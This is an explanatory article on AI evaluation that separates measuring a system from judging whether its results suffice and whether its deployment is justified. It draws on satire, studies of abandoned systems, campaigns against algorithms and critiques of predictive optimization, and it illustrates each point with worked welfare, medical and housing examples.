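# Deployment-or-not questions in AI evaluation

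## Measuring an AI system and deciding whether to deploy it

AI evaluation is the systematic testing of what an artificial intelligence system can do, tends to do, or causes. Developers evaluate a system while building it and again before releasing it, and companies, regulators and customers consult the results when they choose what to sell, permit or buy. Deployment means putting a system into use, by the public or inside the developer's own organisation. Researchers have mostly measured how well systems perform. They have paid less attention to whether anyone should build or use a given system at all, which good test results do not settle.

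It helps to separate three questions: what the system does (measurement), whether that is good enough against a stated bar (sufficiency), and whether to deploy the system, given its purpose, the alternatives to it and the people it affects (justification). *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for getting from test results to deployment decisions, similarly separates the test result, the assessment of the evidence and the decision, on the grounds that testing alone does not determine whether to deploy, restrict, repair or stop a system. Nobody has yet validated the method in practice, but the distinction holds whether or not the method works.

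### What evaluations and benchmarks measure

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a system's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or potential impacts, before or after deployment. A benchmark is a narrower kind of evaluation, a standardised test that lets people compare systems on a fixed set of tasks, usually by a numerical score. A thousand mathematics problems with an answer key are a benchmark. An expert who spends a week trying to trick a chatbot into giving instructions for making a poison is also evaluating it, but without a benchmark.

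A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model (one that can perform many different tasks) at or near the most capable level of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability and sets no fixed threshold for model size or computing power. A model that counted as frontier two years ago may therefore no longer count as one.

*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) divides an evaluation into three steps, in which the evaluator picks a target, turns it into a concrete test, and judges the result against a threshold or aim. The second step involves choices that reasonable people could dispute. To find out whether an assistant spreads misinformation, an evaluator could count its false statements, test how often users believe them, or track how misinformation spreads through society as more people use assistants.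 An assistant might do well on the first test and badly on the second.

The final step is to judge whether the measured results are sufficient for deployment. Gabriel and colleagues treat "safe enough" and "good enough" as normative judgments. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) likewise treats a model's percentage score on a benchmark as descriptive and the claim that the model is safe enough as normative.

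Benchmark scores can mislead even as descriptions of a system. Bengio and colleagues report a study of language models that developers had adjusted to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. A score may also cover only part of what is deployed. Srivastava points out that a language model with good results can end up connected to a tool that moves money, behind an approval step that reviewers treat as a formality. The customer then deploys all of this together, although the benchmark tested only the model.

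### When a result is good enough

Judging whether a system's performance is sufficient takes more than comparing one number with another. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a skin cancer app whose makers advertised "99.8% accuracy" in detecting melanoma. Because melanoma is rare, a program could reach similar accuracy without finding any cancers. If two in every thousand moles were malignant, labelling every mole harmless would be right 99.8% of the time.

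Accuracy in this sense gives a missed cancer the same weight as a false alarm. An evaluator can correct for that by multiplying the penalty for one type of error, but then has to choose the multiplier. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that even to believe a valid multiplier exists, one must assume that a patient's death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service, which some ethicists reject.

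Evaluators next have to decide whether the program should match the average dermatologist or the best one. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues say this depends on the program's role. If a hospital uses the program instead of a dermatologist's yearly check-ups for high-risk patients, it would have to beat the dermatologists. A weaker program may be enough if it only supplements visits to a general practitioner. Evaluators therefore need to know what the system is for and what would happen without it before they can set a sensible standard, and these are already parts of the justification question.

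### The same score, opposite decisions

Deployment decisions can differ greatly even when the system's score is the same. Suppose two welfare offices each receive 10,000 application forms, of which 500 contain a mistake. Both offices can buy the same program, which catches 90% of the faulty forms and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones. In each office, it would flag 1,400 forms, 450 with a mistake and 950 without.

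In the first office, a clerk telephones everyone whose form the program flags and offers help. The clerk makes 950 unnecessary calls, and 450 people get a mistake corrected early. The second office stops payments to everyone with a flagged form until they prove that the form is right, so 950 households that filled in the form correctly lose their income. A sensible manager would deploy the program in the first office but not in the second, even though the program, its score and the number of mistakes are the same in both.

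Setting a higher bar for the second office could make its plan much less harmful, but justification would still be a separate question from sufficiency. If the program wrongly flagged only one correct form in a thousand, nine or ten households would suffer instead of 950. But if a telephone call corrects the same 450 forms, stopping the payments adds only harm, however accurate the program is. The manager might reply that stopping payments deters fraud, but the program's score has no bearing on that argument, which is about the purpose of the scheme.

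The score also doesn't show who the 950 households are. A fairness test might compare error rates between groups of claimants, but *Making AI Evaluation Deployment Relevant Through Context Specification* (2026) says it is unclear whether such model-level measures reliably track who benefits and who bears the burden in practice.

### *A Mulching Proposal*

The best-known test of the distinction is *A Mulching Proposal*, a satire by Keyes, Hutson and Durbin (2019) in the form of a research paper. They present an algorithm for a scheme to turn elderly people into nutritious slurry, as a remedy for food insecurity and an ageing population. They audit the algorithm for fairness, accountability and transparency, a prominent set of ethical standards for algorithms, improve it, and report "a more ethical and beneficent system".

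The joke works because each standard can be meaningfully applied to the scheme. An auditor can check whether the algorithm picks unfairly from some groups, whether people can contest its choices, and whether anyone can see how it reached them, and the algorithm can improve on all three. Such an audit doesn't address the objection that killing people is wrong in principle, because it starts from the assumption that the scheme will go ahead.

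Risk formulas can have the same blind spot. Srivastava calculates the expected loss from a system's failures as a product:

expected loss = P(failure) × P(harm, given failure) × average severity of that harm

A mulching system that works exactly as its makers intend has a failure probability of zero, so the product is also zero, even though everyone the algorithm selects dies. An evaluator who looks only for malfunctions would miss this harm. Srivastava is aware of the problem and treats harm from intended behaviour as a separate pathway, outside the formula.

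*Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026) returns to the theme of the earlier satire and shares two of its authors. It describes a fictional company that adjusts its mulching models to the values of 32 communities and certifies them with the help of a benchmark of 4,000 scenarios, which "does not measure moral correctness; however, it is widely used". The paper satirizes the hope of building human values into AI by technical means. Its fictional researchers brush off criticisms, including the complaint that deployment has become a forced choice, in which everybody assumes that some AI system must be used and nobody considers other ways to meet the need.

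The satire shows that good results on fairness, accountability and transparency are not enough to justify deployment, since the system it describes has good results but no justification. Such audits still have value, because a system with an acceptable purpose can treat people unfairly. The satire gives little help with ordinary disputes, because no reader will defend its system's purpose. With a welfare program or a medical app, people disagree about whether the purpose is acceptable, and someone has to settle that disagreement.

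### A mediocre system with a worse alternative

A system may also score poorly and still deserve deployment. In another invented case, based on the melanoma example, 100 people in a remote district with no dermatologist have a melanoma. The general practitioners, working alone, would refer 60 of them to a distant hospital. With the help of a program, they would refer 75. A dermatologist would refer 90.

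Replacing a dermatologist with the program would be a bad idea, because 15 people would miss a referral they would otherwise have received. But compared with the district's current care, the program would get 15 more people referred. Whether that benefit justifies deploying it depends on other facts, such as how many healthy patients would make the long journey unnecessarily and whether patients would ignore a changing mole after an all-clear. A middling score alone is not a reason to reject the program.

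This type of argument is easy to abuse because it compares the program only with what the district has now, and a travelling dermatologist who visited every month might be better than both. Hong and colleagues mock the narrow version of the comparison through a citizen who is glad at least to have a say in how the AI decides to kill. The case for a mediocre system depends on which alternatives were considered, so formal tests of purpose and need include an explicit question about them. There are also reasons to hold a machine to a higher standard than the person it replaces. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues mention that people may find its decisions harder to contest, that training it takes resources, and that it may be biased. When a system does something entirely new, there is no existing practice to compare it with, and the decision depends on whether its potential harms are acceptable.

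### Where decisions fall, and which ones can be reversed

Deploying an AI system usually involves more than one decision. The developer of a frontier model can face most of the decisions below, roughly in this order, while a hospital that buys a finished product may face only the last.

| Decision point | What someone decides | What a later change of mind can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a project | Whether to build the proposed system | Almost everything |
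| Training | Whether to spend the data and computing power that produce the model | The developer can delete the model but not recover the cost |
| Internal use | Whether the developer's own staff may work with it | The developer can switch it off, though its past actions stand |
| Limited access | Whether selected outsiders may use it | The developer can withdraw access |
| General release | Whether the public may use it on the developer's servers | The developer can correct or withdraw it for everyone at once, though not the effects of past use |
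| Open weights | Whether anyone may download the model itself | Very little, because the copies remain |
| A particular application | Whether an organisation uses it for a given task | The organisation can stop, but some harm may be permanent |

Deployment decisions differ most sharply in whether the developer releases the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer. Bengio and colleagues explain that websites hosting the files can take them down, which stops many casual users, but determined people can still find copies elsewhere. Those people can also remove the model's safeguards, and the developer cannot make anyone install a corrected version. If the model runs only on the developer's servers, one fix reaches every user. Some developers therefore release a model to progressively larger groups and look for problems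 while they can still withdraw it.

The earlier points are not perfectly reversible either. Other developers can train a "student" model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation, so some of the stronger model's abilities may remain in other models after its developer withdraws it. Thieves could copy an unreleased model's weights, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about a system's use and failures may be impossible to recover later if nobody collects it from the beginning.

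A decision can also be reversible when its consequences are not. The second welfare office could drop the program in an afternoon, but a family that had lost its home in the meantime would not get it back. Srivastava's method rates any irreversible consequence as high-consequence, even where a safeguard exists.

Approval at one stage of deployment does not carry over to the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that a system assessed under restricted access may present different risks once it has more powerful tools, has different users or operates within a different institution. Approval for use by a hundred outside testers is therefore weak evidence about whether to release the system to the public.

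### The four verdicts

A go/no-go judgment is a decision on whether a system should proceed past one of these points. It can end in four ways:

- Yes: the system goes ahead as proposed.
- Yes, with conditions: it goes ahead within stated limits, for example only for certain users, only with a human check, or only until a set date.
- Not yet: it stops for now, because something is missing that further work could supply, such as a test result or a safeguard.
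- No: it does not go ahead, and better results on the same tests would not change that.

The skin cancer program in the remote district might get a yes with conditions, including a reassessment if a dermatologist becomes available. People are most likely to confuse the last two verdicts, which is harmful because a "not yet" gives the developer a target to work towards. A "not yet" for the mulching system would lead its makers to improve it. A "not yet" also needs a target fixed in advance. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) advises evaluators to specify which decision depends on a test before they build it. Without that step, a developer can read almost any result as permission to deploy. Where evidence is missing altogether, Srivastava's rule is never to treat an unresolved question as a sign of safety, which rules out a plain yes.

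*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026), a study of why organisations drop AI systems, defines non-development as deciding not to build a proposed system, and abandonment as deciding to stop building or using one. Abandonment can happen at any stage, from early data collection to years after deployment. A later "no" need not be abandonment, since a developer may refuse to publish a model's weights but still offer the model through an app. Chappidi and Singh regard abandonment as neither good nor bad in itself. Dropping the program in the second welfare office would spare 950 households, while dropping the one in the remote district would leave 15 people with melanoma without a referral.

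## Why AI evaluation rarely asks whether to deploy

Evaluators have known for at least thirty years that they could ask whether anyone needs the system they are testing. In 1994 the European Commission invited a group of experts to draft guidelines for assessing its speech and language technology projects. *Report of the Study Group on Assessment and Evaluation* (Crouch, Gaizauskas and Netter, 1995) divides assessment into verification ("are we building the system right?") and validation ("are we building the right system?"). Its list of measures for spoken-language systems includes the benefit of a system compared with human performance, with the bracketed note "do we really need such a system".

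The group did raise the question, so the gap can't come from nobody having thought of it. But the question appears only once, beside handling time and error analysis, and the group proposed to answer it by comparing the machine with a person. That comparison could show that a dictation program is slower than a typist, but not whether anyone should be recording the conversation. The group's definition of a user covers the people who operate a system and the people who pay for it, but not people like welfare claimants, who are affected by a system without using it. Its mandate was also narrow, because the Commission assigned value for money to a different level of assessment. The group could therefore ask whether a project served its users but not whether the programme was worth funding.

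Researchers have since offered several explanations for why the question stayed marginal. They are compatible with one another, but they point to different remedies.

### Scores that people can compare

To compare systems on a benchmark, the organisers have to give them all the same task. In the 1990s the US defence research agency ARPA ran competitions in message understanding and text retrieval. Every entrant performed the same task on the same subject matter for the same hypothetical users, so differences in the results came from the systems. Deciding whether to deploy a system requires examining the task and the users, which the organisers had fixed in advance.

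Crouch and colleagues report that under this format, teams adopted techniques that had worked well for others, and competition kept developers from growing complacent. They also warned that technical scores could diverge from usefulness. Hardly anyone had checked whether the standard scores for language systems tracked how useful the systems were to users.

Later benchmark designers have also had to deal with models outgrowing their tests. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, consider a benchmark obsolete at release if the best model already scores 80%, and suggest that frontier models should initially score between 0.1% and 10% on a new one. They describe three reasons for evaluating a model: a builder checks that a change has not broken it, a customer compares it with rivals, and a scientist asks how far the field has come. None of these requires anyone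 to ask whether a particular use is a good idea. A customer reading a leaderboard has usually already decided to use a model and is choosing which one.

This explains benchmarks well. It doesn't explain why audits and expert testing, which need not produce a ranking, mostly leave the question alone too.

### What machine-learning papers value

A second explanation is that evaluators inherited their priorities from machine-learning research. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most-cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They annotated more than 3,500 sentences from the papers' abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions, and recorded every quality presented as desirable.

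Performance appeared in 96 of the papers and generalisation (working well on data the model has not seen) in 89. Quantitative evidence, efficiency, novelty and building on past work each appeared in more than three quarters. No paper mentioned autonomy, justice or respect for persons. Authors mostly gave technical reasons for their work. 68 papers mentioned no societal need, 17 named one without explaining the connection, 11 explained it somewhat and 4 explained it rigorously. Two papers referred to possible negative effects, and only one discussed them.

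The counts of societal needs and negative effects are more reliable than the counts of values, because two annotators reading the same paper agreed substantially on whether it addressed a need or a harm, but only moderately on which values it expressed.

The sample is limited evidence about evaluation. Birhane and colleagues chose influential papers, not typical ones, and the most recent are from 2019, before chatbots became widely used. Many machine-learning papers also propose a general method, such as a faster way to train a network, which nobody deploys on its own. Still, the counts show that an author could become one of the most cited in the field without ever making a case for using the work.

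It is harder to establish whether this habit then spread. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (2022) describes a plausible feedback loop in which emphasis on performance steers later researchers towards more work on performance. However, *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) still lists as future work a test of whether the values in papers correlate with citations and funding. Corporate money is another possible cause. The share of papers in the Birhane sample with at least one company-affiliated author rose from 24% to 55% over the decade, but this alone does not show that companies changed what authors valued.

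### Late tests, commissioned by the builder

AI evaluation may rarely ask whether to deploy because of when tests happen, more than because of anyone's values. *The Situate AI Guidebook* (Kawakami, Coston and colleagues, 2024), a study of public agencies in the United States, reports that teams commonly leave discussion of basic constraints, such as whether suitable data exist, until late in a project. By then they have invested in the idea and are reluctant to consider others. Michigan's unemployment insurance agency used a fraud detection program for more than two years before realising that over 90% of the program's fraud flags were false. The program had affected hundreds of thousands of people.

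A late test can favour going ahead even when nobody is reluctant to stop. Suppose an agency plans a program that will cost $1 million and bring benefits worth $300,000. A sensible manager would reject it at the start. But once the agency has spent $900,000, the same manager would approve it, because finishing costs only another $100,000 and brings $300,000 in benefits. The second decision is rational, yet the agency ends up $700,000 worse off than if someone had asked at the start.

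Whoever orders a test tends to choose its question. In the Commission's language projects, the teams mostly assessed themselves, with some outside monitoring. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) notes that capability tests often serve to guide the next round of development. A developer who wants to know what to fix will not commission a study of whether to stop. This evidence is indirect because it concerns what tests are for, not what evaluators would ask if someone else paid them. But it suggests that running the same tests earlier would not be enough if the developer still chose the question.

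### Toolkits and rules that start from a system

Ethics specialists have tried to broaden the questions, mainly by writing toolkits of checklists, software and worksheets that help developers build AI responsibly. Kawakami and colleagues say that most of these toolkits are written on the assumption that someone has already decided to develop the tool. They deliberately avoided that assumption in their own guidebook, which they designed with public agencies and community groups.

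*Seeing Like a Toolkit* (2022) examines who is supposed to use AI ethics toolkits. It analyses 27 toolkits, chosen from 57 candidates for variety and for signs that practitioners used them. The toolkits often called for wide participation, but they largely treated ethics as technical work for individual technical staff and gave little advice on dealing with power inside an organisation. That matters for deployment because a data scientist can rerun a fairness test but can seldom cancel a product. Earlier research that the paper reviews found that pressure to ship quickly discouraged such staff from raising ethical concerns. *The ethico-politics of design toolkits*, a review of earlier surveys of toolkits, concludes that most toolkits rest on a reductionist idea of ethics, which limits the change they can bring about.

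Law can have a similar effect. El Filali and Bedar point out that the European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, and developers of some general-purpose models to evaluate them by state-of-the-art methods, but says little about what an evaluation must contain. A provider can meet both duties by managing a product's risks without showing that anybody needs it. Such rules rest on the assumption that a system will be used if its risks can be controlled. The Act makes exceptions for some categories of use, which it prohibits outright because lawmakers have already decided against deployment.

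### How organisations drop AI systems

Perhaps evaluators can safely ignore the question of whether to deploy a system because someone else asks it. Chappidi and Singh looked for evidence of this in two places. The first was the AIAAIC Repository, a public database of incidents and controversies involving AI and other algorithms, which is compiled by volunteers and held 2,109 entries in October 2025. They searched the field that records how the organisation responded for words such as "suspension" and "withdrawal", and found 143 cases. They then removed 52 that did not involve an AI system or in which the organisation had only changed the system or later brought it back.

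That left 91 cases of abandonment, less than 5% of the database. In 77 of them (85%), the organisation dropped the system after deploying it. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91, and the most common were bias and privacy, with 41 cases each.

The second source was a survey of practitioners. After removing people who had not worked on AI systems, Chappidi and Singh had 28 respondents, who described 12 abandoned systems and 5 more that they thought their organisation should have abandoned but did not. They also described 23 projects that they considered justified. The reasons in the two samples look very different:

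| Factor in abandonment | Repository (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback or resistance from stakeholders | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Difficulties in development | 23 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of resources | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several factors. The survey column includes the 5 systems that went ahead anyway. The study's text gives somewhat different repository counts for four factors (for example, 48 instead of 45 for stakeholder feedback), but the four most frequent factors are in the same order.

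Neither column describes AI projects in general. A system usually enters the repository because it caused a public controversy, which is much more likely once people are using it and more likely still if it seems unethical. An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose organisations quietly dropped 900 systems before launch and 100 after launch because of a scandal, and the repository included half of the scandals but only one in a hundred of the quiet cases. It would contain 50 systems dropped after deployment and 9 dropped before. About 85% of the dropped systems in the repository would have been deployed first, compared with 10% of all dropped systems.

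The survey includes projects that never made the news, but it relied on 28 volunteers, recruited through open calls on professional networks, who chose which projects to describe. They were more inclined to report work that had continued than work that had stopped. Insiders may also be more comfortable criticizing a project's data than its purpose. With only 17 cases, a few different volunteers could have changed the order of the factors.

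Even so, the survey gives some idea of how teams decide to stop. One team wanted to identify fishing vessels with high-risk labour practices but gave up while still defining the problem, partly because reliable examples of offenders were hard to get. Another respondent warned a client that a program for extracting details from leases might invent them, but the client "favored an AI-integrated solution first". Few respondents reported a formal process for deciding whether to build, and most named no procedure for individuals, teams or the organisation. If that is typical, then when evaluators leave the decision to others, often nobody in particular is responsible for making it.

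### Campaigns against algorithms

If an organisation has not considered whether to use a system, people outside it may force it to consider the question. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns to make organisations abandon harmful algorithms. By the time of the study, the organisations had abandoned 24 of the systems, at least in some places, and were still using the rest.

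The campaigns tended to pass through six phases, though not always in order. Somebody discovered that the algorithm existed or did harm; critics gathered evidence; they spread it; they argued with the owner; the owner or an authority decided what to do; and the organisation removed the system and dealt, or failed to deal, with its effects. Pittsburgh police had experimented with crime-prediction software for more than a year before the public learned of it. Oregon officials ended a four-year pilot of a program for screening child welfare reports two weeks after an Associated Press story about it.

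Most of the abandonments came after deployment, usually because the owner chose to stop. Courts could force an unwilling owner to stop, but that took years. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement. Stopping late was also awkward for owners. When a court ruled against a similar program in Arkansas, officials had to improvise a new way of allocating care. Most owners did not revisit decisions the algorithm had already influenced, so wrongful rejections usually stood.

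Critics could do more when they learned about a system before it was used. Missouri published its plan for a home care algorithm before using it, which gave legal aid groups and researchers a chance to work with nurses and estimate the algorithm's effect on 1,200 patients. Johnson and colleagues report that early notice sometimes led owners to drop a system before it could hurt anyone.

These numbers are not success rates. The researchers picked cases that covered many fields and had enough public documentation, and stopped adding them when new ones no longer produced new themes. Campaigns that failed without press coverage were therefore unlikely to be included. Public sources also give an owner's stated reasons, which may not be the real ones, and the researchers suspect that shareholders and financial forecasts sometimes played a part. The cases do show that people already affected often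 bring the deployment question to an organisation.

### The case for a neutral evaluator

Many evaluators would say that asking whether to deploy a system is not their job. Birhane and colleagues observe that hardly anyone argues outright in print that machine learning is neutral, but that related claims are common: long-term effects are too hard to predict, social effects lie outside a researcher's expertise, and whoever deploys a system with bad data is at fault.

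1. What a system does is a matter of fact, and evaluators can establish it by testing.
2. Whether to deploy the system depends on values as well, such as how much risk is worth taking and whose interests count.
3. Evaluators have no special expertise in those values and no mandate to settle them for other people.
4. Somebody who does have a mandate, such as a minister, a board or a regulator, can take the results and decide.
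5. Evaluators who take sides on deployment will lose the trust of those who disagree, and may start to shade their measurements.
6. Evaluators should therefore measure, and leave the decision to others.

There are good reasons for evaluators to measure systems and leave the decision to deploy them to others. If a parliament has approved a benefits scheme after a proper debate, a software tester should not be able to cancel it because they dislike it. Measurements can also have great influence without a recommendation. The Gender Shades audit measured how accurately commercial facial recognition worked for people of different races and genders, and Johnson and colleagues found that many organisations cited it when they later suspended the sale or use of the technology.

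El Filali and Bedar similarly propose separating risk assessment from evaluation. Risk assessment identifies possible harms and determines which are acceptable, while evaluation tests whether failures occur, how often and under what conditions.

### Values inside the measurement

The argument's first step is its weakest, because testing establishes facts but somebody has to choose which ones. Weidinger and colleagues wrote in 2023 that "evaluation is never neutral", because evaluators decide what to test, how to measure it and which results count as good. The welfare program described earlier shows how the choice of measure can affect a decision. It classifies 9,000 of the 10,000 forms correctly, so an evaluator can truthfully call it 90% accurate. But 950 of the 1,400 forms it flags are fine, so the evaluator can also truthfully say it is wrong about two thirds of the people it flags. A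 manager who reads only the accuracy figure is more likely to buy the program.

A defender of neutrality can reply that the evaluator should report both figures and let the manager weigh them. That is good practice and solves much of the problem, but the manager can't weigh results from tests that nobody ran. An evaluator with a month could measure error rates more precisely or interview families who lost their payments, and the manager will learn only the results of whichever the evaluator chose. In Spain, a non-profit organisation telephoned women whom the police had assessed with a program for predicting domestic violence and asked about their experience. Testing the program on past records would not have supplied the same information.

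Pass marks are even harder to keep neutral. El Filali and Bedar themselves call evaluation "decisional", because its results directly determine whether an organisation deploys a system, withdraws it or gives it more autonomy. Suppose a company releases any update that passes an automatic test, and the system handles a million requests a day. An engineer who sets the pass mark at 95% instead of 99% accepts up to 50,000 failures a day instead of 10,000, assuming the test reflects real use. If nobody else reviews the pass mark, the engineer has made much of the release decision, even without formal responsibility for it.

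There is little good evidence for the fourth step, that somebody with a mandate will decide. Few of the practitioners in Chappidi and Singh's survey knew of a formal process, and several of the campaigns began because an agency had started using an algorithm without telling the public. *Beyond Model Readiness* (2026), a paper on AI in public services, recommends that where authority over deployment is diffuse, assessments should go to a governance committee with a clear route for escalating unresolved problems. Without a similar arrangement, a test result can become the deployment decision by default.

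### What remains of the division of labour

The fact that measurement involves values doesn't justify letting evaluators decide whether to deploy and so have the final say over everyone else's values. The points about mandate and trust still hold, especially when the evaluator works for the developer.

Evaluators need to consider the deployment decision, because a sensible test depends on the system's purpose and the alternatives to it. Someone with authority over that decision should set the pass mark before the results come in, and evaluators should state which choices they made themselves and what they left untested.

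Evaluators can assess the institution that will use a system, as well as the system itself, without claiming the right to decide whether to deploy it. It is largely a factual question whether an agency can keep a system running, support audits and respond when something goes wrong. *Beyond Model Readiness* proposes assessing both the institution and the system, and revisiting the assessment at each stage, to improve deployment judgments rather than produce a single readiness score.

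An evaluator working this way would tell the welfare office that planned to stop payments how many households would lose money by mistake, compare that plan with telephoning people, and add that nobody had tested whether stopping payments deters fraud. The manager would still have to make the decision and be accountable for it.

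## Purpose, need and alternatives as tests of a technology

Computing researchers have proposed several sets of questions about a system's purpose, the need for it and the alternatives, and Norway has written some into law.

To compare the questions, suppose a housing association has 300 flats to let and 1,000 applicants. It is considering a program that scores applicants by how likely they are to fall behind with the rent, and it plans to turn away those with the highest scores.

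### Questions to ask before building

Baumer and Silberman (2011), in *When the Implication Is Not to Design (Technology)*, addressed researchers in human-computer interaction, who study how people use computers and design systems for them. These researchers often examined why a system had failed but rarely concluded that it was out of place. Baumer and Silberman suggested that they ask:

- Could an equally viable low-tech or no-tech approach replace the technology?
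- Might the technology do more harm than the situation it addresses?
- Does the technology solve a version of the problem that suits a computer, and leave the actual problem alone?

They illustrate the search for alternatives with a proposal to put temperature sensors in gardens to show where tomatoes would grow best, which a gardener could learn by asking the neighbours. Their example of harm is a hand-held device for taking notes in church, which churchgoers feared would disturb their "inner stillness". They use carbon calculators to show how a problem can be changed into one that suits a computer. A calculator can compare the emissions of a hybrid car and an ordinary one, but it leaves out the disposal of the hybrid's battery and does little to suggest buying a bicycle instead.

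The housing association has low-tech alternatives too. Its staff could telephone tenants after a first missed payment, or ask applicants for a guarantor. Harm is harder to judge. The association must refuse 700 applicants with or without the program, so the program only changes which applicants are refused. But if other landlords buy similar programs, the same families may be refused everywhere. The program also solves a more convenient problem than the real one, which is that some people can't afford the rent. Ranking applicants by risk doesn't make the rent more affordable.

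These questions help people notice neglected options, but they don't settle disputes, since people would mostly disagree about whether a telephone call is "equally viable". Baumer and Silberman wanted researchers to report when a study suggested that something should not be built, and to describe which designs they had abandoned and why. They had built systems themselves and did not want researchers to stop building.

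*When Not to Design, Build, or Deploy* (Barocas, Biega and colleagues, 2020) was a 90-minute discussion at the ACM FAT* conference on fairness, accountability and transparency, held in Barcelona in January 2020. The listed speakers came from universities and from Facebook, Google and OpenAI. The organisers asked which values should guide a refusal, how an engineer could defend one to superiors, and what happens after a moratorium. They also pointed out that an engineer who objects typically has no say, because someone more senior decides. Their abstract does not answer these questions.

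### Whether the system works at all

Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, argue that people should ask whether a system does its job before weighing its benefits against its drawbacks, since there is little to weigh if it doesn't. They complain that even critics of AI tend to assume that it works, and so debate how to make a system fair or explainable when it may be useless.

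They looked through the AIAAIC Repository when it held just over 800 cases, and kept 283 from 2012 to 2021 in which the technology itself had failed. They sorted the failures into four groups:

- Impossible tasks, such as inferring criminality from a face.
- Engineering failures. The developers of Idaho's home care formula had to discard two thirds of their records because of errors and data that made no sense.
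- Failures after deployment, when conditions or users differ from what the designers expected.
- Communication failures, when sellers overstate what a product can do.

In one housing case, RealPage, a company that screens tenants for landlords, wrongly reported that Davone Jackson had an arrest record. He lost a place in low-income housing and lived in a motel room with his nine-year-old daughter for nearly a year. The error was in a background report rather than a prediction of default, but a program that predicts default from such reports would use the same incorrect data.

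The housing association should therefore ask the seller for evidence that high-scoring tenants default more often than others, preferably among its own tenants. Without that evidence, the verdict should be "not yet". If no available data could support the prediction, the verdict should be "no".

Raji and colleagues chose cases of failure, so their numbers don't measure how often AI fails, and the cases are too old to show how well current systems work. They also admit that "working" is hard to define. A system can meet a vendor's modest claims without solving the customer's problem, while a standard of "meeting everyone's expectations" would count every ethical complaint as a failure to work. Working is also a matter of degree, since a program that is slightly better than guessing works slightly. Checking function first still makes sense, because it is often easier to measure than fairness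 or need, and a failure can end the discussion early. Passing that check doesn't settle whether to deploy a system, since the mulching algorithm also worked.

### Seven objections to predicting what people will do

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) make a stronger claim about predictive optimization, which they define as using machine learning to predict a person's future and then making a decision about that person based on the prediction. The tenant program fits this definition, but a program that applies a written income limit does not, because it doesn't learn its rule from data or predict anything.

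They make seven objections, which apply to the tenant program as follows:

| Objection | In the tenant program |
|---|---|
| A good prediction may not lead to a good decision | Knowing who will default doesn't show whom the association could help |
| Developers predict what they can measure, not what matters | Eviction filings stand in for inability to pay, though some tenants withhold rent over repairs |
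| The training data differ from the people the system judges | The association has payment records only for applicants it accepted |
| Nobody can predict social outcomes accurately | Many tenants default after losing a job or falling ill, which old records may not foreshadow |
| Technical fixes cannot remove unequal performance between groups | Reliable payers in a poorer group get more false flags |
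| Proper appeals use up the time the system saves | Applicants need to see and correct their data before someone else gets the flat |
| People adapt to the measure | Applicants borrow at high interest to keep a clean payment record |

The gap between prediction and decision depends on the association's purpose. Suppose it wants to prevent defaults and can pay for debt advice for 50 tenants. Fifty tenants have lost their jobs and have an 80% risk of default, which advice would cut to 75%. Another 50 have a 40% risk because they budget badly, and advice would cut it to 10%. If a program picks the tenants at highest risk, the advice would prevent two or three defaults, whereas advising the other 50 would prevent 15.

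Defenders of prediction reply that some decisions need only a forecast. To decide whether to carry an umbrella, you need to know whether it will rain, and carrying one doesn't change the weather. Wang and colleagues say they have found no policy problem that is really like this. But a landlord who cares only about unpaid rent comes close, because an applicant who never moves in can't default. The objection to prediction has much more force against a housing association that exists to keep people housed. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper co-written by all four authors from *Against Predictive Optimization*, returns to this gap between prediction and intervention.

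The objection about groups rests on arithmetic. Suppose there are two groups of 1,000 tenants, with 100 defaulters in the first and 200 in the second. The program catches 60% of the defaulters in each group, and half of its flags in each group are correct. In the first group it flags 60 defaulters and 60 of the 900 reliable payers, or about 7%. In the second it flags 120 defaulters and 120 of the 800 reliable payers, or 15%. Reliable payers in the second group are more than twice as likely to be falsely flagged, although a flag is equally likely to be correct in both groups. The developer could equalize the false-flag rates only by making flags less reliable in one group or by catching a different share of its defaulters.

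To test the objections, Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 possible examples of predictive optimization, and picked eight with serious consequences, including programs for bail, hiring, credit and child welfare. They report concrete or partial evidence for all seven objections in all eight cases. But they count evidence from similar systems and their own analysis as partial, and for the life insurance program they have only partial evidence for every objection. Several objections also apply to people. For example, a letting officer acting on a hunch can't foresee an illness either, and may be harder to audit.

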